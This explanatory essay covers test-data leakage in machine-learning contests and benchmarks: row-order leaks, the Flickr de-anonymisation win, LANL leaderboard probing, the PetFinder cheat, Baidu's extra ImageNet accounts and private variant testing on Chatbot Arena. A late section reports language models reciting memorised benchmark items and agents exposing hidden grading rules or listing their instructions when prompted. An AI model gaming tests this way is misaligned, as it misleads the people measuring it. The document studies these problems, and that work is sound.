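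Suppose the first list was originally 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and comes out as 30, 10, 50, 20, 40. A contestant who guesses that it started in ascending order can work out the rearrangement: third, first, fifth, second, fourth. Reversing the same rearrangement on the second list restores its original order too, even if its values give no clue to that order. This is a leak whenever the original order is related to the answers, for instance because the rows ran from fastest to slowest. Each list looks random on its own, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the fault.

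Sculley and colleagues do not say how the TalkingData leak was discovered, or what the organisers did about it or about the shared seed.

An organiser could catch some of these faults with little effort by training a model only on features that should be irrelevant, such as file date, file size and position in the file. Its AUC should stay near 0.5. This check would have caught the SETI timestamps, and also the TalkingData row order if position was counted within each timestamp. It would probably have missed the 16-bit rounding and the repeated seed.

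The code competitions that Packt describes are only a partial defence. Contestants cannot browse the test files for odd patterns, but they can still find a pattern in the training files, such as one in the row order, and write a program that looks for it in the hidden test files.

### What happens when contestants process both sets together

Most models need some preparation of the inputs first, and in an ordinary contest, where the test inputs are public, many contestants prepare the training and test sets in one go:

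1. They join the training rows and test rows into a single table.
2. They calculate statistics over the whole table, such as the average of each column or the median with which to fill in missing values.
3. They use those statistics to change every row.
4. They separate the two sets again and train the model on the training rows.

By the fourth step, the training inputs depend on the test inputs. Suppose a column has the values 2, 4 and 6 in the training set and 10 and 18 in the test set. Subtracting the training average, 4, turns the training values into −2, 0 and 2. Subtracting the average of all five values, 8, turns the training values into −6, −4 and −2 instead. A model trained on this second version receives some information about the test set, because the shift reflects that test values in this column tend to be higher.

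This particular information is nearly useless. The shift doesn't change the distances between training rows, and a model that adds up weighted inputs can cancel it with a different constant. A decision tree, which compares values with thresholds, can move the thresholds by the same amount.

Choosing which columns to keep by how well they predict the label is different because it requires labels. A contestant cannot do this with the contest's test rows, whose labels are hidden. But most contestants also hold back some of the labelled rows to test their own models. If they use those rows when choosing columns, their test results become unreliable.

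In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example. They generated 200 rows with 10,000 columns of random numbers and random yes-or-no labels, so no model could really do better than 50%. They kept the 25 columns most closely related to the labels across all 200 rows before setting aside a quarter of the rows for testing. Their model scored 76% on those 50 rows.

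The columns had no real connection with the labels, but among 10,000 columns, some will correlate with the labels by chance. The correlation between a random column and 200 random labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√200, or 0.07, so the best 25 of 10,000 columns will have correlations of roughly 0.21 or more, positive or negative. Because the selection used the test labels, these chance correlations extend to the test rows. If the selection had used only the 150 training rows, the chosen columns would have matched the training labels but been random in the test rows.

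### How common it was in 2022

Yang and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such mistakes in notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run their code. The program follows each table through the notebook without running the code, and distinguishes operations that treat every row separately from those that combine rows, such as taking an average. If an operation that combines rows includes test rows and its result reaches the training data, the program reports "preprocessing leakage". It also reports test rows used directly for training and test data used repeatedly with no fresh set for a final check.

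The team applied it to 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found at least one of the three problems in 29.6% of them. Preprocessing leakage occurred in 12.3%. Leaks of any kind were less common in the tutorials, at 16.2%.

The researchers collected notebooks from two Kaggle contests, one on who survived the sinking of the Titanic and one on house prices. They took the 200 with the most votes and the 200 most recent from each, and could analyse 670 of the 800. Preprocessing leakage appeared in 56.1% of the popular notebooks and 55.8% of the recent ones, more than four times the rate on GitHub. The program could not detect the other two problems because contestants do not have the test labels.

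The true share may have been higher. When the researchers checked 100 GitHub notebooks by hand, they found 59 real cases, 19 of which the program had missed. Only one of the 41 cases it reported was wrong. But the researchers had picked the two contests because the data needed a lot of preparation, and they warn that these contests don't represent Kaggle as a whole.

The researchers say that contestants often "exploit" this kind of leakage, and they suspect that releasing the test inputs encourages it. However, their program detects a pattern in the code, not the reason somebody wrote it or its effect on the score. When they reran some notebooks with and without the leak, the accuracy often changed only marginally or not at all, though old notebooks are hard to run and they did not test many. They argue that the habit is still worth breaking, because people copy code from popular contest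 notebooks into work where the test set is supposed to be unseen.

Programming libraries offer pipelines as a remedy. A pipeline bundles the preparation with the model and calculates every statistic from the training rows alone. Only 5.5% of the GitHub notebooks used one, and 18.1% of those still had preprocessing leakage, often because the author had left part of the preparation outside the pipeline.

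### Contests with different rules

Contests differ on whether they allow this. In the 2022 RecSys Challenge, an annual contest on recommendation systems, contestants used what shoppers had looked at during a visit to predict what they would buy. The rules prohibited any use of the test visits in training and required contestants to make the prediction for each visit without knowledge of the others, even earlier ones.

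The organisers inspected the teams' code and found several violations. Landia (2022) explained to contestants in *RecSys Challenge submissions re-opening for a week* that almost all of the teams with violations had combined the training and test visits to construct new inputs. The later training step used only the training visits, so it looked correct on its own. The organisers considered these honest mistakes and reopened submissions for about a week instead of disqualifying the teams. Afterwards they checked the new entries and contacted some of the leading teams before publishing revised results. They could make these checks only because teams had to submit their code as well as their predictions.

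By contrast, a 2024 contest on the Japanese platform SIGNATE placed no restriction on using the test data, although it banned submissions labelled by hand. Under rules like these, contestants can use the test data for much more than shared averages. Code that NVIDIA published from a contest on listening times trains a first model, uses it to fill in the missing labels of the test rows, and trains a second model on the training and test rows together. The filled-in labels are guesses, so no true answers leak, but the second model is fitted to these particular test rows and may do less well on others.

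This can also go wrong within the contest. According to 安部, the winning SETI team tried it and found that the model began to treat anything that looked like a test recording as a positive, because it had learned the background noise of the test set.

### Measuring the effect of each mistake

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared five mistakes under the same conditions. The experiment used eight data sets (six public and two artificial) and three kinds of model: logistic regression, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a method that classifies a row by its five nearest neighbours. Sharma split each data set at random into 75% training and 25% test rows, and did so five times. For every combination, Sharma trained one model correctly and one with the mistake, and compared their AUC on the same test rows:

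inflation = AUC with the mistake − AUC without it

Eight data sets, five mistakes, three models and five splits make 600 such pairs. The split, model and measure are the same within each pair, so only the mistake can explain the difference. Because runs on the same data set resemble one another, Sharma averaged the fifteen results for each data set and treated the eight averages as the evidence. The table gives the results in points (hundredths of AUC), with medians calculated from Sharma's figures for each data set.

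| Mistake | How Sharma introduced it | Mean inflation (95% interval) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | Replaced a category by the average label of its rows, test rows included | 2.42 (0.62 to 4.89) | 0.7 |
| Feature selection | Chose the 25 best columns using all the labels | 1.93 (0.63 to 3.39) | 0.8 |
| Duplicates | Copied 20% of the test rows, with labels, into the training set | 1.52 (0.40 to 2.80) | 0.5 |
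| Scaling | Calculated averages and spreads from all rows | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.0 |
| Imputation | Filled gaps with medians from all rows | −0.11 (−0.28 to 0.02) | 0.0 |

The first three mistakes pass test labels to the model, and each raised the score. The other two use only the test inputs and had a negligible effect.

The effects varied widely between data sets. Target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs but only 0.01 on a set of wines, where the correct model already had an AUC of 0.997 and had almost no room to improve. Without the survey, the average for target encoding falls from 2.42 to about 1.4. The effects also varied by model. Duplicates raised the AUC by only 0.65 points for logistic regression but by 2.55 for random forests, because trees can memorise individual rows.

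Target encoding leaks more when fewer rows share a category. Suppose a category has two rows, a positive one in the training set and one in the test set. The category's average label is 1 if the test row is positive and 0.5 if it is negative, so the test row's own label makes up half of the average used as its input. With 50 rows, it makes up only a fiftieth. Sharma tested this with logistic regression on a category unrelated to the label, and found an inflation of 5.87 points at about two rows per category, 2.87 at five, 1.24 at ten and 0.61 at fifty.

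The figures for target encoding and feature selection are not typical of real projects, because Sharma added the meaningless category, with about five rows per value, and between 150 and 300 columns of random noise for the feature selection test. More noise columns or fewer rows per value would have produced larger effects.

Contestants can make the three harmful mistakes only with labelled rows they have held back themselves. Their own estimate of the model's performance is then too high and they may choose the wrong model, but the mistakes do not raise their leaderboard score. The exception is a contest whose organisers have left copies of test rows in the training set.

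The last two rows of the table correspond to what contestants can do with the test inputs. They suggest that most of the leaks Yang and colleagues found on Kaggle changed the scores very little. But the experiment tried only scaling and filling gaps with medians, not more powerful uses of the test inputs such as training on filled-in labels. It also split every data set at random. Knowing the test inputs tells a contestant much more in a contest such as SETI, where the test recordings differed from the training recordings. Sharma leaves out changes over time and inputs that stand in for the label, and expects that real leaks can have far larger effects than those in the experiment.

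Whether an effect is negligible also depends on the contest's winning margin. The interval for scaling reaches 0.03 points, which equals the winning margin in the 2015 KDD Cup. Eight data sets are too few to rule out an effect that is far too small to matter in practice but could still change who wins.

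## The 2011 social network contest: test answers found outside the contest

The leaks described so far were in the files that contestants downloaded, but the answers may also be available elsewhere, however well those files are prepared. In January 2011 a team won a Kaggle contest on predicting friendships largely by working out who the anonymous users were and looking up their contacts, with the organisers' consent. Another team lost its title in a pet adoption contest after secretly using answers it had looked up. Language models can now contain answers to old contests without anyone having looked for them.

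### The task and the source of the data

The IJCNN Social Network Challenge, named after the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, ran for nine weeks from 8 November 2010 and attracted 119 teams. Contestants received a graph with 1.13 million nodes and 7.24 million edges. Each node was a user of an unnamed social network, and each edge meant that one user had listed another as a contact. Random numbers replaced the users' names.

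The test set contained 8,960 pairs of users. Half were real links that the organisers had removed from the graph, and half were pairs with no link. Contestants estimated the probability that each pair was a real link, and Kaggle scored them by AUC. The public leaderboard used a random 20% of the pairs, but the final ranking used all of them.

The usual approach, link prediction, assumes that similar users, such as those who share many contacts, are more likely to be linked. In *Graph-based Features for Supervised Link Prediction*, Cukierski, Hamner and Yang calculated 94 measures of similarity for each pair of users and combined them with a random forest. Their AUC of 0.9695 put them in second place.

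The winners took another route, described in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein, 2011). During the contest, participants learned on the forum that the data came from Flickr, a photo-sharing website. The organisers had collected it in June 2010 by crawling the site, using a program that visits one user after another and records their contacts. From mid-December, the winning team ran its own crawl and recorded the contacts of about two million users.

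The two crawls were six months apart, but for users whose contact lists appeared in both, about 98% of the contest's links still existed (6.55 million of 6.66 million). If the team could match the numbered nodes to Flickr users, it could look up most test pairs instead of predicting them.

### Matching the nodes

The team had no names to work with, so it matched the two graphs by their structure. It began with the users who appeared on the most contact lists, because users who are popular in one large sample tend to be popular in another. Of the 30 most popular users in the contest graph, 27 were also among the top 30 in the team's crawl.

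To work out which was which, the team measured how much the followers of each pair of popular users overlapped. It used cosine similarity, which is the number of shared followers divided by the square root of the product of the two follower counts.

Suppose two users have 900 and 400 followers and share 300 of them. Their similarity is 300 / √(900 × 400) = 0.5. If a crawl reaches a random tenth of those followers, the counts fall to about 90, 40 and 30, and the similarity stays about 0.5. A partial crawl therefore roughly preserves these values, so the team could look for the same pattern in both graphs.

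In a blog post, Narayanan (2011) recalls staring at a page of these numbers for a couple of hours before writing down a correct mapping for ten users. After the contest, the team automated this step with simulated annealing, a search method that starts from a random matching and repeatedly swaps pairs. It keeps swaps that improve the fit and, less and less often, some that don't.

From these ten "seeds", the matching spread through the graph. For each unidentified node, the program compared its already identified neighbours with those of candidate Flickr users. Suppose a node and a Flickr user each have six identified neighbours and share five of them. Their similarity is 5 / √(6 × 6) = 0.83. The program accepted a match if it met three conditions:

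- The node and the Flickr user shared at least four identified neighbours.
- Their similarity was at least 0.5.
- The best candidate beat the second best by at least 0.2.

The program used each accepted match as an identified neighbour when matching other nodes. On an ordinary laptop, the first stage took a few hours and identified about 120,000 nodes, 99.3% of them correctly. A second stage with looser conditions concentrated on the test set and took about 20 minutes.

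By the end, the team had candidates for 79.7% of the users in the test set. It could look up a pair only if it had identified both users, which it had for 64.7% of the pairs, and 95.2% of those identifications were correct. Most of the other pairs included a user with very few contacts, so the program had too little to compare.

### Predicting the remaining links

For the final entry, the team looked up only the pairs it was most confident about, which reduced the share looked up from 64.7% to 57.0% but raised the accuracy to 98.7%.

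Some of the other users had several possible identities. For pairs that included such a user, the team checked every combination of candidates against Flickr and made a definite prediction only if all the combinations agreed. This only produced predictions of "no link", because two randomly chosen users are very unlikely to be linked, so the candidates nearly always included at least one unlinked combination.

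The team predicted the remaining test pairs with a random forest, using 25 measures from ordinary link prediction. They trained it on test pairs whose answers they had already looked up.

| Method | Share of test pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up identified pairs | 57.0% | 98.7% correct |
| Unanimous candidates | 18.7% | 98.1% correct |
| Random forest | 24.3% | AUC 0.881 |
| Complete entry | 100% | AUC 0.981 |

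Without the looked-up answers, the team would probably have finished behind Cukierski and colleagues instead of winning. Its random forest alone had an AUC of 0.953 on the whole test set, and even that score was too high because the forest had trained on some of the same pairs.

The runners-up also benefited from a leak, though a smaller one. Their AUC was 0.03 to 0.04 higher on their own validation data than on the leaderboard, so they looked for differences between that data and the test set. The test set had far fewer users with a single link than their own sampling produced. They concluded that if a user in the test set was connected to only one other user, the pair was real. They rebuilt their validation data to match, and their leaderboard score improved. The rule reflected how the organisers had chosen the pairs and would not help predict friendships on Flickr.

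### Whether it was a fair win

Once the winners had a clear lead on the public leaderboard, they told the organisers what they had done and offered to withdraw. The organisers found the method acceptable and noted its novelty. The winners say they took part to draw attention to the risk of de-anonymisation in such contests. Narayanan had known about the idea since 2006, when a colleague pointed out that contestants could use it to look up answers in the Netflix Prize, a contest on predicting film ratings.

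Other arguments favour the winners. Flickr contacts were already public, so nobody lost any privacy. Matching two partial crawls of a network was itself a research result. Outside data can also be a legitimate way to improve predictions, so a contest that bans it may produce worse methods.

KDnuggets' *Defeating Machine Learning* (2011) noted that the organisers had intended participants to use machine learning and had replaced users' names with numbers to prevent cheating. Narayanan and colleagues themselves concede that de-anonymisation undermines such a contest's aim of advancing machine learning. Cukierski and colleagues describe their own result as "the best score which did not de-anonymize the dataset".

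The organisers' consent is a good reason to let the team keep its win, but 0.981 is still not a useful estimate of how well a method predicts friendships. A website that wants to suggest new contacts cannot look up links that do not exist yet. The looked-up links were therefore illegitimate information by the definition in *Leakage in data mining*, whatever the rules allowed. A private split would not have revealed this leak, because the team could look up private pairs as easily as public ones.

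Narayanan and colleagues recommend that contests restrict outside data, but doubt that a rule is enough. The Netflix Prize required potential winners to hand over their code and a description of their method, which would catch a team that had looked up every answer. It might not catch a team that had looked up some answers and trained an ordinary model on them to gain a small advantage, because winning entries combine many models with a huge number of parameters, where the looked-up answers could go unnoticed.

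They also have little hope for better anonymisation. Researchers had tested the existing methods for graphs only on small networks, and only against attackers who did not have a second copy of the network. Differential privacy adds calculated noise to guarantee mathematically that the published results reveal almost nothing about any one person. But it would limit the algorithms contestants could use, and might require organisers to answer queries instead of releasing a file.

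### A published graph of the LANL test data

In 2019, Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a Kaggle contest in which an academic article revealed part of the answer. The article showed the overall shape of the test data, but not the answer to any single row.

*Laboratory earthquake forecasting* (Johnson, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest, which ran from 10 January to 3 June 2019, attracted 4,521 teams and paid $50,000 in prizes. The data came from a machine that forces blocks of steel past each other until they slip, producing a small artificial earthquake. Contestants received 2,624 short recordings of the machine's sounds and had to predict how many seconds remained before the next slip. The score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true times.

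About a month before the contest ended, someone reported on the forum that the data probably came from a particular experiment. An article about that experiment contained a graph that matched the training data exactly and continued into what was apparently the test period. Sculley and colleagues confirm that a research paper had described the test data, with summary statistics and a graph, and that a few teams used the paper to their advantage. They do not report how much those teams gained.

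The shape of the graph is useful on its own. Suppose the time between slips was 10 seconds in the training data but 14 seconds in the test data. The remaining time counts down steadily to zero, so its median is 5 seconds in training and 7 in the test. A contestant who always predicted 5 would have an average error of 3.79 seconds on the test data, while one who had seen the graph and predicted 7 would have an error of 3.5. With a real model, a contestant could stretch all the predictions in the same way.

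One team combined the article with probe submissions, as a team member explains in Towards Data Science's *How to LB probe on Kaggle*. The public leaderboard used about 13% of the recordings, but contestants did not know which ones.

- Predicting 10 seconds for every recording gave an error of 5.982, and predicting 20 gave 15.982. The error rose by exactly 10, so no public answer was above 10.
- The team then predicted 10 again but changed 60 recordings to 10,000, and the error rose to 293.051. Each public recording among the 60 adds 9,990 to the total error. Ten such recordings out of 348 give a rise of 9,990 × 10 / 348 = 287.069, which is exactly the observed difference. The public split therefore had 348 recordings.
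- To find out which ones they were, the team tested 30 recordings at a time. It raised their predictions above 10 by 0.348, 0.696, 1.392 and so on, doubling each time. If a recording was public, its change raised the score by 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and so on. A rise of 0.005 could only mean that the first and third were public and the rest private.

This last step took 88 submissions, or 44 days at two a day. Further probes indicated that the public recordings covered two countdowns, one starting at 9.72 seconds and the other at 4.5 seconds. The team estimated the gaps between the recordings from the total length of the test period, which the article gave. It could then list the 348 public answers almost exactly but did not know which recording each one belonged to.

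The team looked for an order that would explain the scores of 353 earlier submissions, 261 of which it had copied from programs that other contestants had shared. It submitted the result, added the new score to the list and searched again. Over 17 submissions, its error fell from 1.641 to 1.104, with a low of 1.080, and the team took first place on the public leaderboard.

The reconstructed answers did not help in the final ranking, which Kaggle based on the private recordings. The graph could help in that ranking because it covered the whole test period.

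### Hidden answers in the PetFinder contest

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption website, held a contest from 28 December 2018 to 28 March 2019 on predicting how quickly animals would be adopted. It wanted to use the winning models to improve the animals' profiles. About 2,000 teams took part, and PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the winners on 10 April.

BestPetting placed first and received $10,000. Nine months after the contest, Benjamin Minixhofer, who had placed sixth and volunteered to help PetFinder.my use the winning models, discovered that the team had cheated. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them (copying them automatically) from PetFinder.my or Kaggle. It had encoded the answers and hidden the decoding steps in functions with ordinary names such as "get_dict".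 DataRobot, a software company, adds that the encoded answers looked like random row identifiers.

The team used a hidden answer for only one pet in ten, so that its score would look realistic. Minixhofer calculated that the entry would have scored 0.4275 without the cheat and finished around 100th. Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, but this does not fit the rest of the account, because correcting a tenth of the predictions would remove about a tenth of the error and raise the score to roughly 0.48. The 0.912 may be what the team could have scored if it had used many more of the answers.

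Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020 for fraudulently obtaining the test data and concealing it, and permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible. That member, who had held Kaggle's highest rank, apologised and promised to return the prize money. The member lost both the rank and a job at H2O.ai on 10 January, according to a note on the company's website above Bhutani (2019), *Takeaways from the World's largest Kaggle Grandmaster Panel*.

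The case closely resembles the one Narayanan and colleagues had warned about, in which a team uses outside answers sparingly and its code does not obviously reveal this. Reading the code eventually exposed the cheat, but only because a volunteer spent months trying to use the code. Minixhofer thought Kaggle should require all winning solutions to be public, which would let many more people look for such tricks.

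### How language models learn old test sets

The Flickr team had to crawl a website and match two graphs, but the developers of a language model may collect a contest's answers while crawling the web for training data. Sculley and colleagues, including Cukierski, the 2011 runner-up, report that every major language model they had tested, open or proprietary, showed "extensive detailed knowledge" of the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets. They give no figures, and knowledge of a test set's contents does not necessarily include its labels.

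*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways in which test questions enter training data. A developer may copy a benchmark's files along with millions of other web pages, or collect blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that discuss the questions. The questions can also appear in the question-and-answer collections that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions. Somebody intends to cheat only in the remaining case, when they deliberately add test items to raise a score. Removing exact copies from the training data is not enough, because a paraphrase can preserve the structure of a question and its solution.

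Contamination is a static leak that can happen unintentionally. The model's developer may not know that the contest exists, and a researcher who later tests the model on it may not know what the model was trained on.

The problem affects research on AI agents that build machine learning models, because researchers often test them on past Kaggle contests. *AgentGA* (2026) compares two such agents this way and reports the share of human contestants they beat. According to its appendix, the training data of the underlying language models may include discussions of leaks, descriptions of useful inputs or complete winning programs for some of the contests. Human contestants may have read some of the same discussions while a contest was running, but not the winning programs published after it ended. An agent that beats them therefore has not necessarily solved the task from scratch.

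Using the same language model for both agents makes each comparison fairer, but one agent might still make better use of what the model remembers. *AgentGA* does not measure this effect and recommends testing on newer contests or ones that are harder to find online.

### What contamination does to scores

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage in detail for public benchmarks instead of contests, testing four base models on 20 benchmarks. A base model has only learned to continue text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

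The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it word for word, including any answer options and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing. In one case a model copied a spelling mistake. The input contained none of these questions, so the model must have learned them in training.

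Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval (short programming problems), 85% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80% of GSM8K (school mathematics problems). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K. No model reproduced any question in MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems.

The researchers then recalculated each score in a separate, ordinary test, counting every leaked question as wrong.

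| Base model | Average score | Score with leaked questions counted as wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |

For two of the models the effect was small, but ERNIE fell from first place to last. The difference may overstate how much the leak raised the score, because a model might have answered many of the leaked questions correctly without having seen them. On GSM8K, for example, ERNIE's score fell from 91.21 to 17.21, but only 19.9% of the questions had no detected leak, so the new score could not have exceeded 19.9. ERNIE answered about 86% of the questions with no detected leak correctly, against 92% of the leaked ones. If the two groups are equally difficult, the leak added only about five points to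 the GSM8K score.

That estimate could also be too low. A model can memorize an answer without reproducing the whole question, so some of the remaining 19.9% may have leaked too.

The researchers also tested agents, repeating two earlier studies. In one test, they checked whether an agent mentioned grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor Kimi K3 on one. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 34 of 66 and Kimi K3 on 6. One task asked for a piece of music in four voices, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact range the hidden test allowed for each voice, though the instructions gave none. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the totals are less certain than the word-for-word matches.

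In the other test, the researchers compared 89 programming tasks with versions in which the requirements or starting code had changed slightly. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the changed versions, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% and 62.5%. Both models may have learned the original tasks too closely, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Neither test measures how many points the agents gained from having seen test material.

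These results may not carry over to past contests. Benchmarks usually publish their questions and answers together, but contest organisers often release the test inputs and keep the labels private. A model is therefore more likely to have learned the winners' methods than the label of each row, and a search for word-for-word copies would miss that.

Sculley and colleagues propose treating any test as leaked once somebody has put it online or sent it to a model over a network. This rule would exclude most past contests from tests of language models, and favours test data created after the models are fixed.

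## Baidu in 2015 and Chatbot Arena in 2025: many tries, one reported score

The Flickr team and BestPetting had obtained test answers, but a score can also mislead when a team has learned none, if it makes many attempts and reports only the best one. In 2015, the organisers of an image recognition contest raised this objection to results from Baidu, a Chinese search company. Ten years later, researchers found that large companies were privately testing many versions of their language models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on public votes, before choosing one to publish.

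### Thirty accounts on the ImageNet server

In the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, contestants sorted 100,000 test images into 1,000 categories. Between contests, teams could also use the scoring server up to twice a week to measure a new method. The server had no private split, so researchers published the error rate it returned.

On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got round the limit of two submissions a week by creating several accounts. A fuller notice from ImageNet (2015), dated 2 June, identified the group as a team from Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, more than 40 of them in the five days from 15 to 19 March. The limit would have allowed about 48 in the whole period.

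According to the organisers, a team that tests many slightly different solutions gains two advantages. It can pick the one that happens to score best, for a small but possibly significant gain, and it can use the test results to decide what to develop next, when it should use the training and validation data for that. The organisers concluded that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams. They asked the team not to submit to the server or the contest for 12 months. The request covered all the contest's tasks because these shared some data.

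The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what the team called a mistake. Baidu then held an inquiry and, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing*, found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to submit more than twice a week. The company dismissed the leader and set up a scientific advisory board.

Wu told AIwire that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless" and that management had requested the apology. Wu argued that the limit on the upload page applied to each person, not each team, so the paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions. But even on that reading, five people could make only ten submissions a week, and Wu conceded that the team had twice exceeded ten. Five people also would not have needed 30 accounts.

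### What the best of 200 attempts is worth

On 11 May, Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, both from February. Simple arithmetic shows how much of that lead could have come from picking the best of many entries.

Suppose a team has 200 equally good models, each with a true error rate of 4.6%. Their scores will still differ by chance, because the 100,000 test images are only a sample. The standard error of one score is √(0.046 × 0.954 / 100,000), or 0.066 percentage points. If the models make their mistakes independently, the best of the 200 scores will on average be 2.75 standard errors, or 0.18 points, better than the true rate. The team would report about 4.42%, but the same model would score about 4.6% on another 100,000 images.

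The team has not learned the answer for any image. Its choice of one entry out of 200 carries at most 7.6 bits of information about the labels (the base-2 logarithm of 200), while specifying the category of a single image takes about 10 bits. The published score overstates the entry's skill because the team chose it for a high score that was partly luck.

Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points, or 220 images. A gain of 0.18 points would explain most of that lead, but only if the 200 models made independent mistakes. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same images, so an easy sample of images helps them all equally. One variant can outscore another only on images that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

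If two models each make 4,600 mistakes and share 4,140 of them, the correlation r between their scores is about 0.9. If all 200 models are this similar, the gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − r), or about 0.32, which reduces it to 0.06 points, roughly a quarter of the lead over Google.

| Equally good entries | Gain if mistakes are independent | Gain if 90% of mistakes are shared |
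|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |
| 48 (the limit) | 0.15 points | 0.05 points |
| 200 | 0.18 points | 0.06 points |
| 1,000 | 0.21 points | 0.07 points |

The gain also grows very slowly with the number of entries. A team that kept to two submissions a week could have gained up to 0.15 points in the same period, so by breaking the limit Baidu would have gained at most 0.03 more points from this kind of luck.

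The organisers' concern about choosing research directions from test results is therefore probably the more serious. The arithmetic above assumes that the team finished all 200 models before seeing any score. If each entry builds on the scores of earlier ones, the gains can accumulate, and different bounds apply.

Neither the organisers nor Baidu published an estimate of the advantage. Baidu had earlier reported an error rate of 5.98%, and picking the best of several equally good models cannot explain an improvement of 1.4 points, so much of the progress was presumably real. But the claim to have overtaken Google rested on the last 0.22 points, where a small advantage matters.

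### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer, so there is no hidden answer key to leak. University researchers launched the site in 2023 under the name LMSYS, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena.

The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method for rating players from the results of their matches. Leaving ties aside, the difference between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other:

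P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 50 points means that A should win about 57% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies used Chatbot Arena before releasing a model. Singh and several of the others work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the investigation after asking the operators in November 2024 why one of Cohere's models was appearing in so few votes, and learning that some companies were testing several variants in private.

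From January to March 2025, the researchers ran a program that took part in 5,864 battles on the site and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta tested its 27 in the month before it released Llama 4 and had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

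These counts are approximate because a model's answer about its origin can be wrong. Some test systems that belonged to the site's operators answered that they were ChatGPT. The survey also coincided with the Llama 4 release, which may make Meta look more unusual than it was. The researchers did not have the private scores, so they could not measure how many points Meta or any other company gained.

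LMSYS's public policy (2024) allowed providers to test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately, after which the site would remove the model. The policy did not mention how many variants a provider could test, so a company could collect a score for each one, release the best and leave the others unpublished.

### How many points private testing adds

The first part of the gain is luck, as in the ImageNet example. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on n votes between equal models has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. They estimate that the best of 50 identical models would score 17.7 points too high, but they approximate the expected maximum of N scores as √(2 ln N) standard errors, which is somewhat too large for 50 models. The more exact value of 2.25 standard errors gives about 14 points. For 27 identical models,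 the gain would be about 13 points.

The researchers also tested this on the site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance easily explains the difference. But a company that could choose which score to publish would take 1069. With this much uncertainty, publishing only the higher of two identical copies' scores adds about 6 points on average.

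Variants usually differ in quality, which makes the best score higher still. In the researchers' main simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. On Chatbot Arena, two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so at least some of it probably reflects a real difference in quality.

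Arena disputed much of this in a point-by-point reply. It put the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also said any provider could test as many variants as the site could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as companies such as xAI and OpenAI.

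In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators criticised an earlier version of the main simulation, which had shown a gain of about 100 points for 20 variants. They objected that the result depended entirely on how much the simulated models varied, which the researchers had chosen themselves. They also argued that the researchers had confused a lucky score with a better model. The operators considered helping a company find its best model part of a benchmark's job.

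The two sides give similar estimates of the gain from luck, about 11 and 18 points for 50 identical variants. They disagree mostly about variants whose true scores differ. In an example from Singh and colleagues, the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the best of 50 variants scores about 56 points above the average one. They call this gap a bias that never disappears, however many votes the site collects.

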